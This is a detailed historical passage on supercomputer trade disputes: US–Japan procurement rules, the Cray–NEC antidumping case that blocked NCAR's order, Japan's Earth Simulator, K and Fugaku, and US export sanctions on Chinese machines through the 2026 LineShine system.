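Governments dominated demand for supercomputers in both countries and bought mostly from domestic manufacturers. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), Cray Research had sold seven machines to private companies in Japan by June 1987, but its first sale to a government agency or university there had come only shortly before. American officials complained that public buyers wrote specifications around Japanese machines and that Japanese companies gave universities discounts of as much as 80%. Ministries then set budgets that assumed these discounts, so foreign bidders could not make an acceptable offer. The newspaper's columnist blamed Japanese government policy for Cray's exclusion, but also described discounts for universities in Texas and Cray's attractive terms for new customers in Asia.

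The United States had its own barriers to foreign supercomputers. "Buy American" rules covered many machines used for classified work or paid for by the Department of Defense, and officials discouraged foreign purchases that the rules did not cover. In 1987 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was ready to lease an NEC machine at a low price. Physics Today reports that the Commerce Department, which suspected NEC of selling below cost, pressed the university to cancel. Three years later a Senate panel approved wording that would have explicitly allowed Livermore to buy from NEC. The Scientist's *Livermore's Purchase Of Japanese Supercomputer Is Blocked* explains that House and Senate negotiators reduced this to permission for "an open competition" at an unspecified time.

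Japan agreed to new purchasing procedures in August 1987 and bought two American supercomputers for public institutions, one from Cray and one from ETA. American manufacturers were still dissatisfied. In 1989 the US government named Japan's supercomputer purchases as a priority under a trade law that allowed it to retaliate, and the two governments exchanged letters on stricter procedures in June 1990.

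The United States Trade Representative's *Japan Supercomputer Procurement Agreement* (1990) covered machines with a peak of at least 300 megaflop/s. Its rules addressed the complaints one by one:

- A buyer had to publish its plans and give suppliers at least 40 days to respond. Later stages had similar minimum periods.
- A company that helped to write the specifications could not bid.
- Buyers had to judge speed by timing programs typical of their own work, normally on an existing machine.
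- Price estimates had to reflect what private customers paid for similar systems, and the Japanese government promised to seek budgets large enough to match.
- A bid that broke Japanese competition law, for example through an unjustly low price, was void.

The timing rule probably suited Cray, because Japanese processors often had higher peak speeds and would have done better in a comparison of specifications. In return, the American trade representative, Carla Hills, confirmed that her government bought supercomputers "without regard to the nationality of the manufacturers". That was hard to reconcile with events at MIT, and Congress weakened the Livermore wording a few months later.

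Cray sold more computers in Japan in the following years, but its best-documented customers there were still companies. Its 1995 backlog for the T90 included orders from many Japanese carmakers and the telephone company NTT. These sales provide little evidence of the agreement's effects, because it applied to public bodies and did not directly affect carmakers.

### The NCAR order

The largest dispute concerned the weather and climate laboratory NCAR, an early Cray customer. In May 1996 the university consortium that ran it, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), chose four NEC SX-4 vector computers. An American company, Federal Computer Corporation, would supply them, along with other equipment and services, under a five-year lease worth $35 million. Cray and Fujitsu were the other finalists. NCAR said that Cray's proposed hardware did not meet its minimum specifications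 and that the NEC machines provided considerably more computing power for the same budget.

On 29 July Cray filed a complaint of dumping, the sale of goods abroad for less than fair value. Under American law two agencies had to investigate. The Commerce Department decided whether the Japanese companies had dumped and by how much, and the International Trade Commission decided whether this had harmed an American industry or threatened to. If both findings went against the importer, customs officers collected a duty equal to the dumping margin:

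margin = (fair value − export price) / export price

Fair value can be the price in the exporter's home market or, if no suitable price exists, an estimate of production cost plus overheads and profit. If an exporter charges $10 million for a machine with a fair value of $15 million, the margin is 50% and the duty is $5 million.

NEC refused to answer the Department of Commerce's questionnaire, so the department used the 454% margin from Cray's complaint, according to its *Notice of Final Determination of Sales at Less Than Fair Value* (1997). This margin implied that the fair value of NEC's machines was more than five and a half times their price. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, Cray said that a system like the one offered for $35 million should cost $100 million, which would be a margin of 186%. The two estimates probably covered different equipment, since the lease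 also included American hardware and services.

Fujitsu answered most of the questions but withdrew in May 1997, saying that it could not finish the section on costs in time. The department searched the business press and found that Fujitsu had sold a four-processor machine to an oil exploration company for $2 million. It adjusted this price because the sale, unlike NEC's, had not gone through an intermediary. It calculated the fair value by scaling Cray's estimate for the NEC system to the number of processors, which gave a margin of 173.08%. The department rejected Cray's proposal of 388.74% as speculative, but the figure it adopted still compared Fujitsu's price with an American competitor's estimate of another Japanese company's costs. Any other Japanese manufacturer would pay 313.54%, the average of the NEC and Fujitsu margins.

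The National Science Foundation, which funded NCAR, announced on 29 August 1997 that it would not pay for the NEC machines, and the deal collapsed. The duty order followed in October and left the department's three rates unchanged, according to the Federal Register.

### Was Cray in danger?

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Vector Supercomputers from Japan* (1997) found that imports threatened to cause Cray material injury. The National Research Council states incorrectly that the commission found Cray had already suffered it. Cray had performed worst in 1995, when Japanese sales were near their lowest. Its revenue from the US government and from companies that mainly served the government had fallen by about $224 million that year, and it was moving towards smaller, less profitable machines. The commissioners thought this made the company vulnerable to Japanese competitors, who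 had spare capacity and were pursuing more American customers. They had details of five contracts for which Cray competed directly with Japanese machines. The Japanese product was significantly cheaper in three, but Cray won three of the five.

The outcome depended heavily on which companies counted as the industry. NEC and Fujitsu wanted the commission to include parallel computers, which would have added IBM and others to the industry and made the imports look much less important. The commission decided that vector machines were a separate product because many programs were hard to move to other kinds of computer, which left Cray as the only company in the industry.

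The two investigations were also less independent than they looked. Marcia Miller, who chaired the commission, treated the very high dumping margins as a sign of aggressive pricing and as support for the finding of a threat, but those margins came largely from Cray's complaint.

NEC had asked the Court of International Trade to stop the Commerce Department's investigation, arguing that officials had already made up their minds. In May 1996, before Cray complained, the department had warned the National Science Foundation about dumping. According to the National Research Council, NEC also pointed to five meetings that the department had arranged with other agencies. The court rejected the suit, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1998. Late that year the trade court ordered the International Trade Commission to reconsider the threat to Cray, but the commission reached the same conclusion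 and the duties remained.

According to USINFO (2001), a US government news service, Cray argued that NEC was selling far below cost to gain a foothold in American public purchasing. This was plausible, because an early sale to a respected laboratory can attract other customers, as Cray had shown by lending its first machine to Los Alamos. *Antidumping in Supercomputers or Supercomputing in Antidumping?*, an economic analysis of the dispute, adds that pricing to drive out a competitor is more likely in an industry with few firms. It also suggests that the complaint could have served as a substitute for research subsidies and government orders, the usual ways of supporting the industry.

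NEC's costs may have been much lower than Cray estimated. Its SX-4 used cheaper CMOS chips, unlike Cray's T90. NEC also made memory chips for the mass market and could spread the cost of research and factories over both businesses. Since NEC did not supply its accounts, the case never established whether it had sold at a loss. The Cato Institute, which opposed the duties, objected to penalising companies that would not or could not answer officials' questionnaires within a few weeks. NEC's refusal left officials with little to use besides its competitor's estimate, which was not necessarily reliable.

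### What the duties cost scientists

NCAR could not upgrade its computers for almost two years. Bill Buzbee, its head of scientific computing, said in 1998 that the decision had given climate modellers outside the United States a significant advantage. He expected American parallel machines to need another one or two years before they could run the simulations that the NEC system could have run in 1996. NCAR's scientists then had to rewrite their main climate models, and the National Research Council reports that they could do very little science in the meantime. After several years of work, their programs as a whole ran at only 4.5% of peak speed on one large IBM system and 5.7% on another.

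NCAR had been more optimistic while the case was open. One of its scientists told the trade commission that moving its programs from vector computers to parallel machines with shared memory would be "a trivial exercise". This claim was useful in the case because it supported the argument that all supercomputers belonged to one industry. Cray replied with a 1995 publication about the trouble NCAR had already had with massively parallel machines. The later results support Cray on this point, but they also mean the duties deprived NCAR of a machine it could not easily replace.

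NCAR would probably have eventually had to rewrite its models anyway, because microprocessors were displacing vector machines worldwide. But with the NEC machines, it could have continued its research while doing so.

The duties did not save Cray's vector business either. American scientists generally considered the T90 overpriced, and many who wanted a Japanese vector machine bought clusters of microprocessors instead. In February 2001 Cray itself asked the Commerce Department to revoke the duties, according to the Federal Register (2001). It had agreed to become the exclusive distributor of NEC's vector supercomputers in North America. The department revoked the duties in May, retroactive to October 2000. By the time of the National Research Council's report, Cray had not sold any of NEC's current SX-6 machines in the United States.

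### The Earth Simulator

NEC meanwhile had a much larger customer in the Japanese government, which in 1997 began a project to build a computer for studying the whole planet. Scientists wanted to predict climate change and phenomena such as El Niño in more detail, and to simulate movements inside the Earth that cause earthquakes. The National Research Council puts the cost at $500 million, about 14 times the value of the NCAR lease. NEC finished the machine in early 2002 at a purpose-built site in Yokohama.

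The Earth Simulator had 5,120 vector processors, each with a peak of 8 gigaflop/s, for a total of 40.96 teraflop/s. Groups of eight processors shared a memory, and a single switch connected the 640 groups, so any two could exchange data directly. The machine reached 88% of its peak on the Linpack benchmark.

The Earth Simulator's fast memory mattered more to climate scientists. Each processor could read 32 gigabytes per second from memory, or 4 bytes for every operation it could perform. Solving equations like those in the HPCG benchmark takes about 6 bytes per operation, so in principle the machine could solve them at two-thirds of its peak speed.

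In 2002 a Japanese team ran a model of the global atmosphere on the Earth Simulator, with grid points about 10 kilometres apart. The program sustained 26.58 teraflop/s, 65% of the machine's peak. NCAR's programs ran at 5.7% of peak on one of its IBM systems. At that efficiency, a computer would have needed a peak of 466 teraflop/s to match the Japanese result, which was more than any computer had even in 2005.

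The Earth Simulator cost about $12 million per teraflop/s of peak speed, and White about $9 million. But White used the same family of processors as the IBM system that ran NCAR's programs at 5.7% of peak speed. At that efficiency, each teraflop/s of sustained climate simulation would have cost about $158 million on White, compared with $19 million on the Earth Simulator. The real difference was probably smaller, because the Earth Simulator's figure is based on one carefully tuned program and White's on NCAR's whole workload, but the specialised machine was still clearly a good buy for this kind of science.

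### The American response

Jack Dongarra called the Earth Simulator a "Computenik", after Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that had alarmed Americans in 1957. Congress held hearings, and agencies set up a joint task force to plan what they called the revitalisation of high-end computing.

DARPA was already preparing its High Productivity Computing Systems programme, and the Japanese success made it easier to justify. The agency thought comparisons of raw speed neglected the months people spent writing and correcting programs, so it asked companies to reduce the total time from a scientific question to its answer. It first paid five companies for designs and then narrowed the field to Cray, IBM and Sun. In 2006 it awarded Cray $250 million and IBM $244 million to develop prototypes, and both companies contributed their own money. Cray's work led to the commercially successful XC series. IBM planned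 to use its design for Blue Waters at the University of Illinois but withdrew in 2011 because of the cost, and Cray built that machine instead. The companies also developed new programming languages, none of which displaced the established ones.

Congress passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act in November 2004. The act required the department to support research on advanced computers and to give scientists from universities, industry and other agencies access to very large machines. Scientists would compete for time on the merit of their proposals. The act authorised $165 million over three years, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

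The department had already chosen Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with Argonne National Laboratory as a partner, to run machines of this kind. Until then, its fastest computers had belonged mainly to the weapons laboratories, where most scientists could not use them. Oak Ridge began with Cray machines, including a vector model, and in November 2009 its Jaguar computer ranked first on the TOP500. Of the three American responses, this one probably did the most for researchers who had envied the Earth Simulator.

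The Earth Simulator kept first place for two and a half years, until IBM's BlueGene/L overtook it in November 2004. American companies still dominated the market, mainly with parallel machines built from mass-produced processors. The National Research Council's assessment, published a few months later, gives little support to the idea that Japan had overtaken American industry. Japan had shown that it could build an excellent vector computer with state funding, but demand for such machines was shrinking.

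The council was more worried about particular users. Weather forecasters could use ordinary clusters because they ran many similar simulations at once, each on a modest number of processors. Climate scientists often needed to follow a single simulation over a very long period, which the council thought clusters could not finish in a reasonable time. American climate scientists could therefore lack the right machine even if American manufacturers were strong. This was a reason for the government to buy or develop specialised computers.

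### The K computer, Fugaku and a successor

Japan planned its next national supercomputer to combine vector processors from NEC and Hitachi with general-purpose processors from Fujitsu. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, NEC withdrew because of the cost of manufacturing its part, and Hitachi left with it. Riken, the state research institute in charge, dropped the vector section and continued with Fujitsu alone.

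The public spending review at which Renho asked why Japan had to be first took place six months later. The government had already spent about half of the total of more than ¥110 billion, and the design had just lost one of its two main parts, so reviewers had better reasons for doubt than the famous question suggests. Supporters argued that Japan would lose the ability to design such machines if it stopped, and the project survived.

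The finished machine, called K after the Japanese word *kei* for 10^16, passed 10 petaflop/s on Linpack in November 2011. It lost first place on Linpack the next year but was more useful than its rank suggested. In 2016, when six computers were faster on Linpack, it took first place on the memory-heavy HPCG test. Riken switched it off in 2019.

Riken and Fujitsu set their targets for Fugaku, the successor to K, in terms of scientific programs, and aimed to run some of them up to 100 times as fast as K did. Fujitsu designed a processor with 48 cores, each able to apply one instruction to several numbers at once, and put very fast memory in the same package. Fugaku led the TOP500 from June 2020 until Frontier overtook it in May 2022. For most of that time it also ranked first on the HPCG benchmark and the one now called HPL-MxP.

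| Machine | Maker | Processors | Best Linpack speed | Share of peak | Memory speed per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator (2002) | NEC | 5,120 | 35.86 teraflop/s | 88% | 4 bytes |
| K (2011) | Fujitsu | 88,128 | 10.51 petaflop/s | 93% | 0.5 bytes |
| Fugaku (2020) | Fujitsu | 158,976 | 442 petaflop/s | 82% | 0.3 bytes |

The last column shows that arithmetic speed grew much faster than memory bandwidth, even in machines designed for science. Fugaku is 12,000 times as fast as the Earth Simulator on Linpack, but its processors together can read from memory only about 1,000 times as fast.

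Neither K nor Fugaku led to large exports, but there was one small sale in the United States that would have been difficult in 1997. The National Science Foundation, which had earlier refused to pay for NCAR's NEC machines, gave Stony Brook University in New York $5 million for a computer built with Fugaku's processors.

Riken is now planning a machine called FugakuNEXT for around 2030. In August 2025 it announced that Fujitsu would design the general-purpose processors and that the American company Nvidia would help design the GPUs, the first in a Japanese flagship computer. Riken again hopes to run programs up to 100 times as fast as on the previous machine, but it expects much of the gain to come from new algorithms and lower-precision arithmetic.

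## China's supercomputers and the American sanctions against them

China's supercomputer centres relied on American chips until 2015, when the US government began to cut off the supply. By then, Chinese engineers had been designing their own processors for years. In June 2026, a Chinese machine with no American processors took first place on the TOP500.

### Who builds the machines and who pays

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, completed China's first supercomputer, Yinhe-1, in 1983, seven years after the Cray-1 appeared. It was a vector machine that performed about 100 million operations per second. NUDT's Yinhe-2 reached 1 gigaflop/s in 1992 and ran weather forecasts.

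Two other groups later joined the university in building supercomputers. The Sunway group is a set of institutes in Wuxi with a chip design centre in Shanghai, and it also has military ties. Sugon, formerly called Dawning, is a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and also sells ordinary servers.

For decades, much of the development money came from a state technology programme called 863, after the year and month of its founding, March 1986. Officials set a target for each five-year plan: petaflop/s computers for 2006 to 2010, about 100 petaflop/s for 2011 to 2015, and an exaflop/s for 2016 to 2020. The science ministry kept several designs in competition by paying all three groups to build exascale prototypes, much as DARPA had done in the 1980s.

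The largest machines went to national supercomputing centres, which serve universities, government departments and companies. The ministry approved the first two, in Tianjin and Shenzhen, in 2009. Provinces and cities usually share the cost. For example, the ministry, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi together paid about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million) for the Sunway TaihuLight computer and its centre there.

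The table shows the four Chinese machines that have led the TOP500. Speeds are in petaflop/s and power is in megawatts.

| Machine | First led the list | Main chips | Peak | Linpack | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | 4.7 | 2.57 | 4.0 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Intel processors and accelerators | 54.9 | 33.9 | 17.8 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | Chinese SW26010 processors | 125.4 | 93.0 | 15.4 |
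| LineShine | June 2026 | Chinese LX2 processors | 2,736 | 2,198 | 42.2 |

### Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2

NUDT built Tianhe-1A for the Tianjin centre from 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs. The GPUs supplied nearly four-fifths of the peak speed. Because they had their own memory, programs had to keep copying data between them and the Intel processors, and the machine sustained only 55% of its peak on Linpack. NUDT's main contributions were the network, which was faster than most commercial ones of the time, and a small number of Chinese processors for supporting tasks.

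Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, used the same design with different parts. Each of its 16,000 nodes, the small computers that make up the larger one, had two ordinary Intel processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators. A Xeon Phi was an Intel chip with 57 simple cores, each with a vector unit. The 48,000 accelerators provided 88% of the machine's peak speed. Tianhe-2 led six consecutive TOP500 lists, and NUDT planned to replace the accelerators with newer Intel ones in 2015 to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflop/s.

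American companies also supplied most of China's other supercomputers. Of the 109 Chinese systems on the TOP500 in November 2015, 108 used American processors.

### The 2015 denial

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship processors and accelerators for certain Chinese supercomputer projects. Intel applied for one and the government refused, a decision that became public in April 2015. In February 2015 the department had also put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, so exports to them needed a licence.

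The regulations allow officials to list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it acts, or might act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. The department's stated reason in the Federal Register (2015) was that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Exporters needed a licence to supply the listed organisations with any product covered by the export regulations, however slow or ordinary. Officials were to consider applications case by case, according to the entry for Guangzhou reproduced in the University of Georgia's *Export Control*.

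The department did not publish its evidence. The suspicion was reasonable, because China had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and had the same motive for simulation as the American laboratories. But the denial came late if its purpose was to prevent such simulations. ASCI's planners had thought 100 teraflop/s would be enough to simulate a weapon in three dimensions, and Tianhe-1A already had a peak speed 47 times as high in 2010. More speed would still have been useful, since the American laboratories also kept buying faster machines after reaching ASCI's goal.

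Intel lost sales immediately, and the Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* describes the listing as a blow to the company and other suppliers. The listing also delayed NUDT's upgrade of Tianhe-2. In July 2015 Lu Yutong, one of the machine's designers, described a Chinese accelerator called Matrix-2000 that would replace Intel's. Such a chip takes more than three months to design, so work on it must have begun before the refusal became public. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached 61.4 petaflop/s on Linpack and appeared on the June 2018 list, about three years later than planned. It still used Intel's ordinary processors, which NUDT already had.

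### TaihuLight and its processor

TaihuLight took first place in June 2016 with processors that the Sunway group had designed. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on Linpack and used less power. The denial can't have prompted the group to design its own processors, since TaihuLight appeared only 14 months after the denial became public, and the group had already built a supercomputer, BlueLight, from its own chips in 2011.

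Each SW26010 processor has 260 cores in four groups. One core in each group manages the work and the other 64 do most of the arithmetic. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the figures behind the peak speed. A calculating core performs 8 operations per cycle at 1.45 billion cycles per second:

256 cores × 8 operations × 1.45 GHz = 2.97 teraflop/s

The four managing cores add 0.09, for a total of 3.06 teraflop/s per processor. The machine has 40,960 processors.

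The designers saved space and power by keeping the cores simple. Each calculating core has 64 kilobytes of fast memory, enough for about 8,000 double-precision numbers, in place of a data cache that automatically keeps recently used numbers nearby. The programmer has to decide what to put in this memory and when to replace it.

TaihuLight's main memory was much too slow for so many cores. It delivered about 136 gigabytes, or 17 billion numbers, per second to each processor. To keep the processor busy, a program had to perform about 180 operations on every number it fetched. Linpack can do this, but most simulations on a mesh can't. The memory supplied about 0.045 bytes per operation, while the equations in the HPCG test need about 6 bytes, so TaihuLight could have reached at most 0.7% of its peak on that test, and it achieved 0.3%.

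Programmers could still get good results with enough effort. Teams using TaihuLight won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, in 2016 and 2017. The second winner, an earthquake simulation, sustained 18.9 petaflop/s, or 15% of peak, after its developers rearranged the program around the small local memories. The need for such work was an easily overlooked drawback of the design, and little of the work could be reused on other kinds of computer.

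### The Entity List additions of 2019 and 2021

In June 2019 the Commerce Department added Sugon and three connected companies to its Entity List, along with the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which has ties to the Sunway group. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Sugon, the institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale development. Officials wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers and that the institute belonged to a research arm of the Chinese army's general staff.

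They had also found that NUDT was still buying goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses missing from its original entry. *Guofang keji* is Chinese for "defence technology", so an exporter checking only the English name could have missed it. Silicon Graphics had similarly said it failed to recognise a Russian weapons laboratory under another name.

Expeditors' *BIS Adds 5 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* notes that the new entries carried a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would normally refuse a licence. This was stricter than the case-by-case review of 2015. The listing particularly hurt Sugon, which had planned its exascale machine around server processors that its partner Hygon made from a design licensed from the American company AMD. It cut Sugon and Hygon off from further American help.

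In April 2021 the US Commerce Department added seven more Chinese organisations to its Entity List, under the same legal test it had used in 2015. They were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the chip designers Sunway Microelectronics, the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and Phytium. The department said they helped to build supercomputers used by the Chinese military, in its modernisation or in weapons of mass destruction programmes.

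Listing chip designers made it harder for China to replace American processors with its own. Phytium designed processors in China but relied on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them, and TSMC reportedly stopped accepting new orders from Phytium. The earlier sanctions had mostly affected finished American chips, but China's own designs were also vulnerable as long as they needed foreign factories.

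### The October 2022 rule

Restrictions on listed buyers do not stop unlisted ones, so on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced a rule based on intended use. Anyone who knew that certain chips, computers or components would go into a supercomputer in China needed a licence, whoever the customer was, and officials would normally refuse one. The department issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports by end use as well as by buyer. The department said that China used supercomputers to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, and for surveillance that violated human rights.

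The rule defines a supercomputer as a machine with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in double precision, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (1,178 cubic metres) or less. That space would hold about 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet. The volume limit presumably distinguishes a single machine from equal computing power spread across ordinary data centres.

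Unlike the old MTOPS limits, this definition applied to the combined performance of the whole system, however many smaller machines it contained. TaihuLight, with a peak of 125.4 petaflop/s, would have qualified six years earlier. About 1,500 Nvidia H100s, each with a double-precision peak of roughly 67 teraflop/s, would also qualify, and many AI clusters are larger than that.

The rule also covered some foreign products made with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that used American equipment could not knowingly make a processor for a Chinese supercomputer without a licence, even if no part of the chip came from the United States. The department applied a broader version of this restriction to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including NUDT, Sugon and the supercomputer centres.

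Officials still depended on exporters to know or find out where a chip was going. Listing an organisation also did not automatically restrict the companies it owned. A September 2025 rule applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but the government suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

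### The machines China did not submit

China had 206 systems on the TOP500 in June 2018, compared with 124 for the United States. Around 2021 it stopped submitting its fastest new machines. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, from Tom's Hardware, links this to the sanctions on Sugon and the Wuxi centre. Jack Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit results, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. His account is second-hand evidence of the government's motives, but it fits the timing. An entry on the list identifies a machine's owner, processor and network, which helps officials decide what to restrict next.

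Scientists still published work done on the unlisted machines. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for simulating a quantum computer on a new Sunway machine, usually called OceanLight. The program used almost 42 million cores and sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in single precision. The result is strong evidence that a machine of roughly exascale size existed, but it does not show that the machine could sustain an exaflop/s in double precision.

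China probably reached exascale first, but Chinese officials never published the results, so outsiders cannot check the runs. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, puts OceanLight's Linpack speed at 1.22 exaflop/s and reports a rumour that it was running by March 2021. He gives 1.3 exaflop/s for a prototype of NUDT's Tianhe-3 in late 2021 and perhaps 1.57 for the complete machine in December 2023. Frontier became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 in May 2022.

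A third machine appears in a paper on training AI models to predict the forces between atoms. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer as having 5,632 nodes with eight GPU-like accelerators each. At 32.7 teraflop/s per accelerator, the peak comes to:

5,632 × 8 × 32.7 teraflop/s ≈ 1.47 exaflop/s

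The paper does not name the chips' maker. Its description would fit products from Hygon, Sugon's partner, but that is a guess.

### LineShine

LineShine was the first Chinese exascale machine to appear on the TOP500 list, and it kept first place in November 2026. The Shenzhen centre, which has been on the Entity List since 2021, began building its new site in November 2022, a month after the end-use rule, and hardware development began in 2023. LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, who had worked on Tianhe-2. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, Lu now directs the national centres in both Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

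The machine's 13.79 million cores are spread over 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about simulating a human-sized brain on LineShine, says every core has a vector unit and a matrix unit. The matrix unit takes the place of a GPU. It apparently multiplies each of eight numbers by each of eight others and adds the 64 products to a table of running totals. These 128 operations match the published peak per cycle. An ordinary vector instruction would multiply the same numbers in only eight pairs and perform 16 operations.

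Linpack can keep the matrix units busy. Dongarra reports that the Linpack problem had about 37.6 million equations. At 8 bytes each, the coefficients filled 11.3 of LineShine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory, and solving the equations at the machine's speed would take four and a half hours. Other programs have to be rearranged to use the matrix units. The developers provide software that does some of this automatically and say that it speeds up calculations on a mesh by up to 4.1 times.

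Without GPUs, programs do not have to copy data between two kinds of processor, and scientists can start with ordinary code and improve only the parts that take the most time. The disadvantage of this design is slower low-precision arithmetic. An LX2 is only four times as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 64-bit ones, which explains LineShine's modest gain on the mixed-precision test. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that one AI model trained at 1.54 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 15% of the peak for the processors it used.

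Memory is still a weakness. Each processor has 32 gigabytes of fast memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, or 0.066 bytes per operation, which is only about one and a half times TaihuLight's ratio and less than a quarter of Fugaku's. LineShine leads the HPCG ranking mainly because it is so large. Cozma cites that lead to argue that LineShine, unlike earlier Chinese machines, is more than a "LINPACK-special", but it is fairer to call it about as well balanced as El Capitan and much less so than Fugaku.

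Dongarra counts 14 papers based on LineShine submitted for the 2026 Gordon Bell prizes, of which six became finalists. One global model with a resolution of 1 kilometre simulates about a year of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice per day of computing. A brain simulation modelled 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 nodes, only about 1% of their peak, because it mostly moves small pieces of data between scattered places in memory. These figures come from LineShine's developers and users.

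### Who made the chips

The Shenzhen centre has not named the company that designed the LX2. Morgan writes that the centre designed it with Huawei. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* is usually cited for attributing the design to Huawei. Tom's Hardware writes that the LX2 could be a Huawei design, a joint design, or the work of a separate developer with state backing.

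The software used on LineShine supports the theory that Huawei worked on its processor. The paper on atomic forces lists KML, Huawei's mathematical library for its own Kunpeng processors, among the programs used on the machine. The first phase of the project also reportedly ran on Kunpeng servers. But LineShine's processors and Kunpeng both use instructions defined by the British company Arm, so another designer could have adapted Huawei's library. Huawei was probably involved, but how much of the chip is its work remains unknown.

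Even less is known about the factory. Dongarra's report lists the manufacturer and production process as "not stated". The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is the obvious candidate, because the sanctions bar TSMC from making such a chip and keep the most advanced production equipment out of China. SMIC would probably use its 7-nanometre process, which is several years behind TSMC's best. This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive, since analysts found TSMC silicon in a Huawei AI processor in 2024, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The Commerce Department is still tightening its checks on factories, most recently in a November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises.

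According to Cozma, two cores in each group of 40 on the chip are switched off. A maker can then sell a chip with a few defective cores instead of throwing it away. This practice is common with large chips, so it does not reveal which factory made the chip or how many chips fail. Cozma also suspects that the fast memory is a Chinese substitute for the standard kind, whose main makers are South Korean and American.

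Nobody has published the machine's cost either. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that the machine's developers used no public funding, which is hard to reconcile with its being housed in a national centre. The report may refer only to central government funding.

China's reasons for submitting LineShine are also uncertain. Tom's Hardware suggests that publicity had become less risky because the machine uses only domestic parts, which left Washington nothing further to cut off. That is probably part of the reason, but it does not explain why OceanLight, which also has Chinese processors, remains unlisted. Addison Snell, an industry analyst, told Reuters that LineShine's speed surprised him less than China's decision to seek recognition for it.

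### Did the sanctions help or hurt?

Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency, calls the sanctions "a catalyst for innovation" and argues that Chinese engineers redesigned their machines when they could no longer rely on foreign chips. The argument makes economic sense. A centre that can buy from Intel has little reason to accept a slower Chinese processor with unfamiliar software. Once sanctions block that option, the centre becomes a major, dependable customer for the Chinese designer. NUDT's replacement of the Xeon Phi and Sugon's loss of AMD as a partner both fit this account.

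The commentary gives the sanctions too much credit for China's move to its own processors. Chinese leaders already wanted independence from foreign suppliers, and China had begun a large state programme for processors and basic software in 2006. BlueLight ran on Chinese chips in 2011, and TaihuLight's processor was well advanced before the United States refused Intel an export licence. The sanctions probably made Chinese leaders more willing to pay for independence and removed the temptation to keep buying American parts. They may have hastened the change by some years, but no one can measure this without knowing what the centres would otherwise have bought.

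The opposite view is that sanctions made Chinese machines later, fewer and more expensive. Tianhe-2A's three-year delay is the clearest example. Morgan adds that the unlisted exascale machines used older production processes, ran hot, took up a lot of space and presumably cost a lot. In his view, these machines still gave China the computing power it wanted for aircraft and nuclear weapons, because the state was willing to pay.

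One of these penalties, a higher electricity bill, has become modest. LineShine achieves 52 gigaflop/s per watt on Linpack, compared with 61 for El Capitan. With El Capitan's efficiency, LineShine would need about 36 megawatts instead of 42. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 6 megawatts would cost about $5 million for a year of continuous operation, which is little for a national project.

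Designing the chips probably costs more. If the LX2 took $500 million to develop and went only into LineShine, its design would add about $11,000 to the cost of each of the machine's 45,360 processors. El Capitan's maker, by contrast, could buy a chip that AMD also sells to other customers. Chinese programmers have also had to adapt to a series of unusual designs, from TaihuLight's local memories to LineShine's matrix units.

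The November 2026 totals from Xinhua, 18 systems for China and 163 for the United States, are a very poor guide to how many large computers China has, so they are weak evidence that sanctions limited the number. China's total fell from 206 largely because owners stopped submitting new machines while the old ones dropped off the list. Many of the earlier systems were also ordinary clusters of American-designed processors in companies' data centres, and such companies could still buy many of these chips.

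A shortage of advanced chips would be hard to detect from a single flagship machine. LineShine needed about 45,000 processors, and a government can reserve that many even if its factories produce few good ones. The largest AI clusters use hundreds of thousands of chips, so limits on manufacturing affect them much more.

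## The Exascale Computing Project and the GPU-based machines

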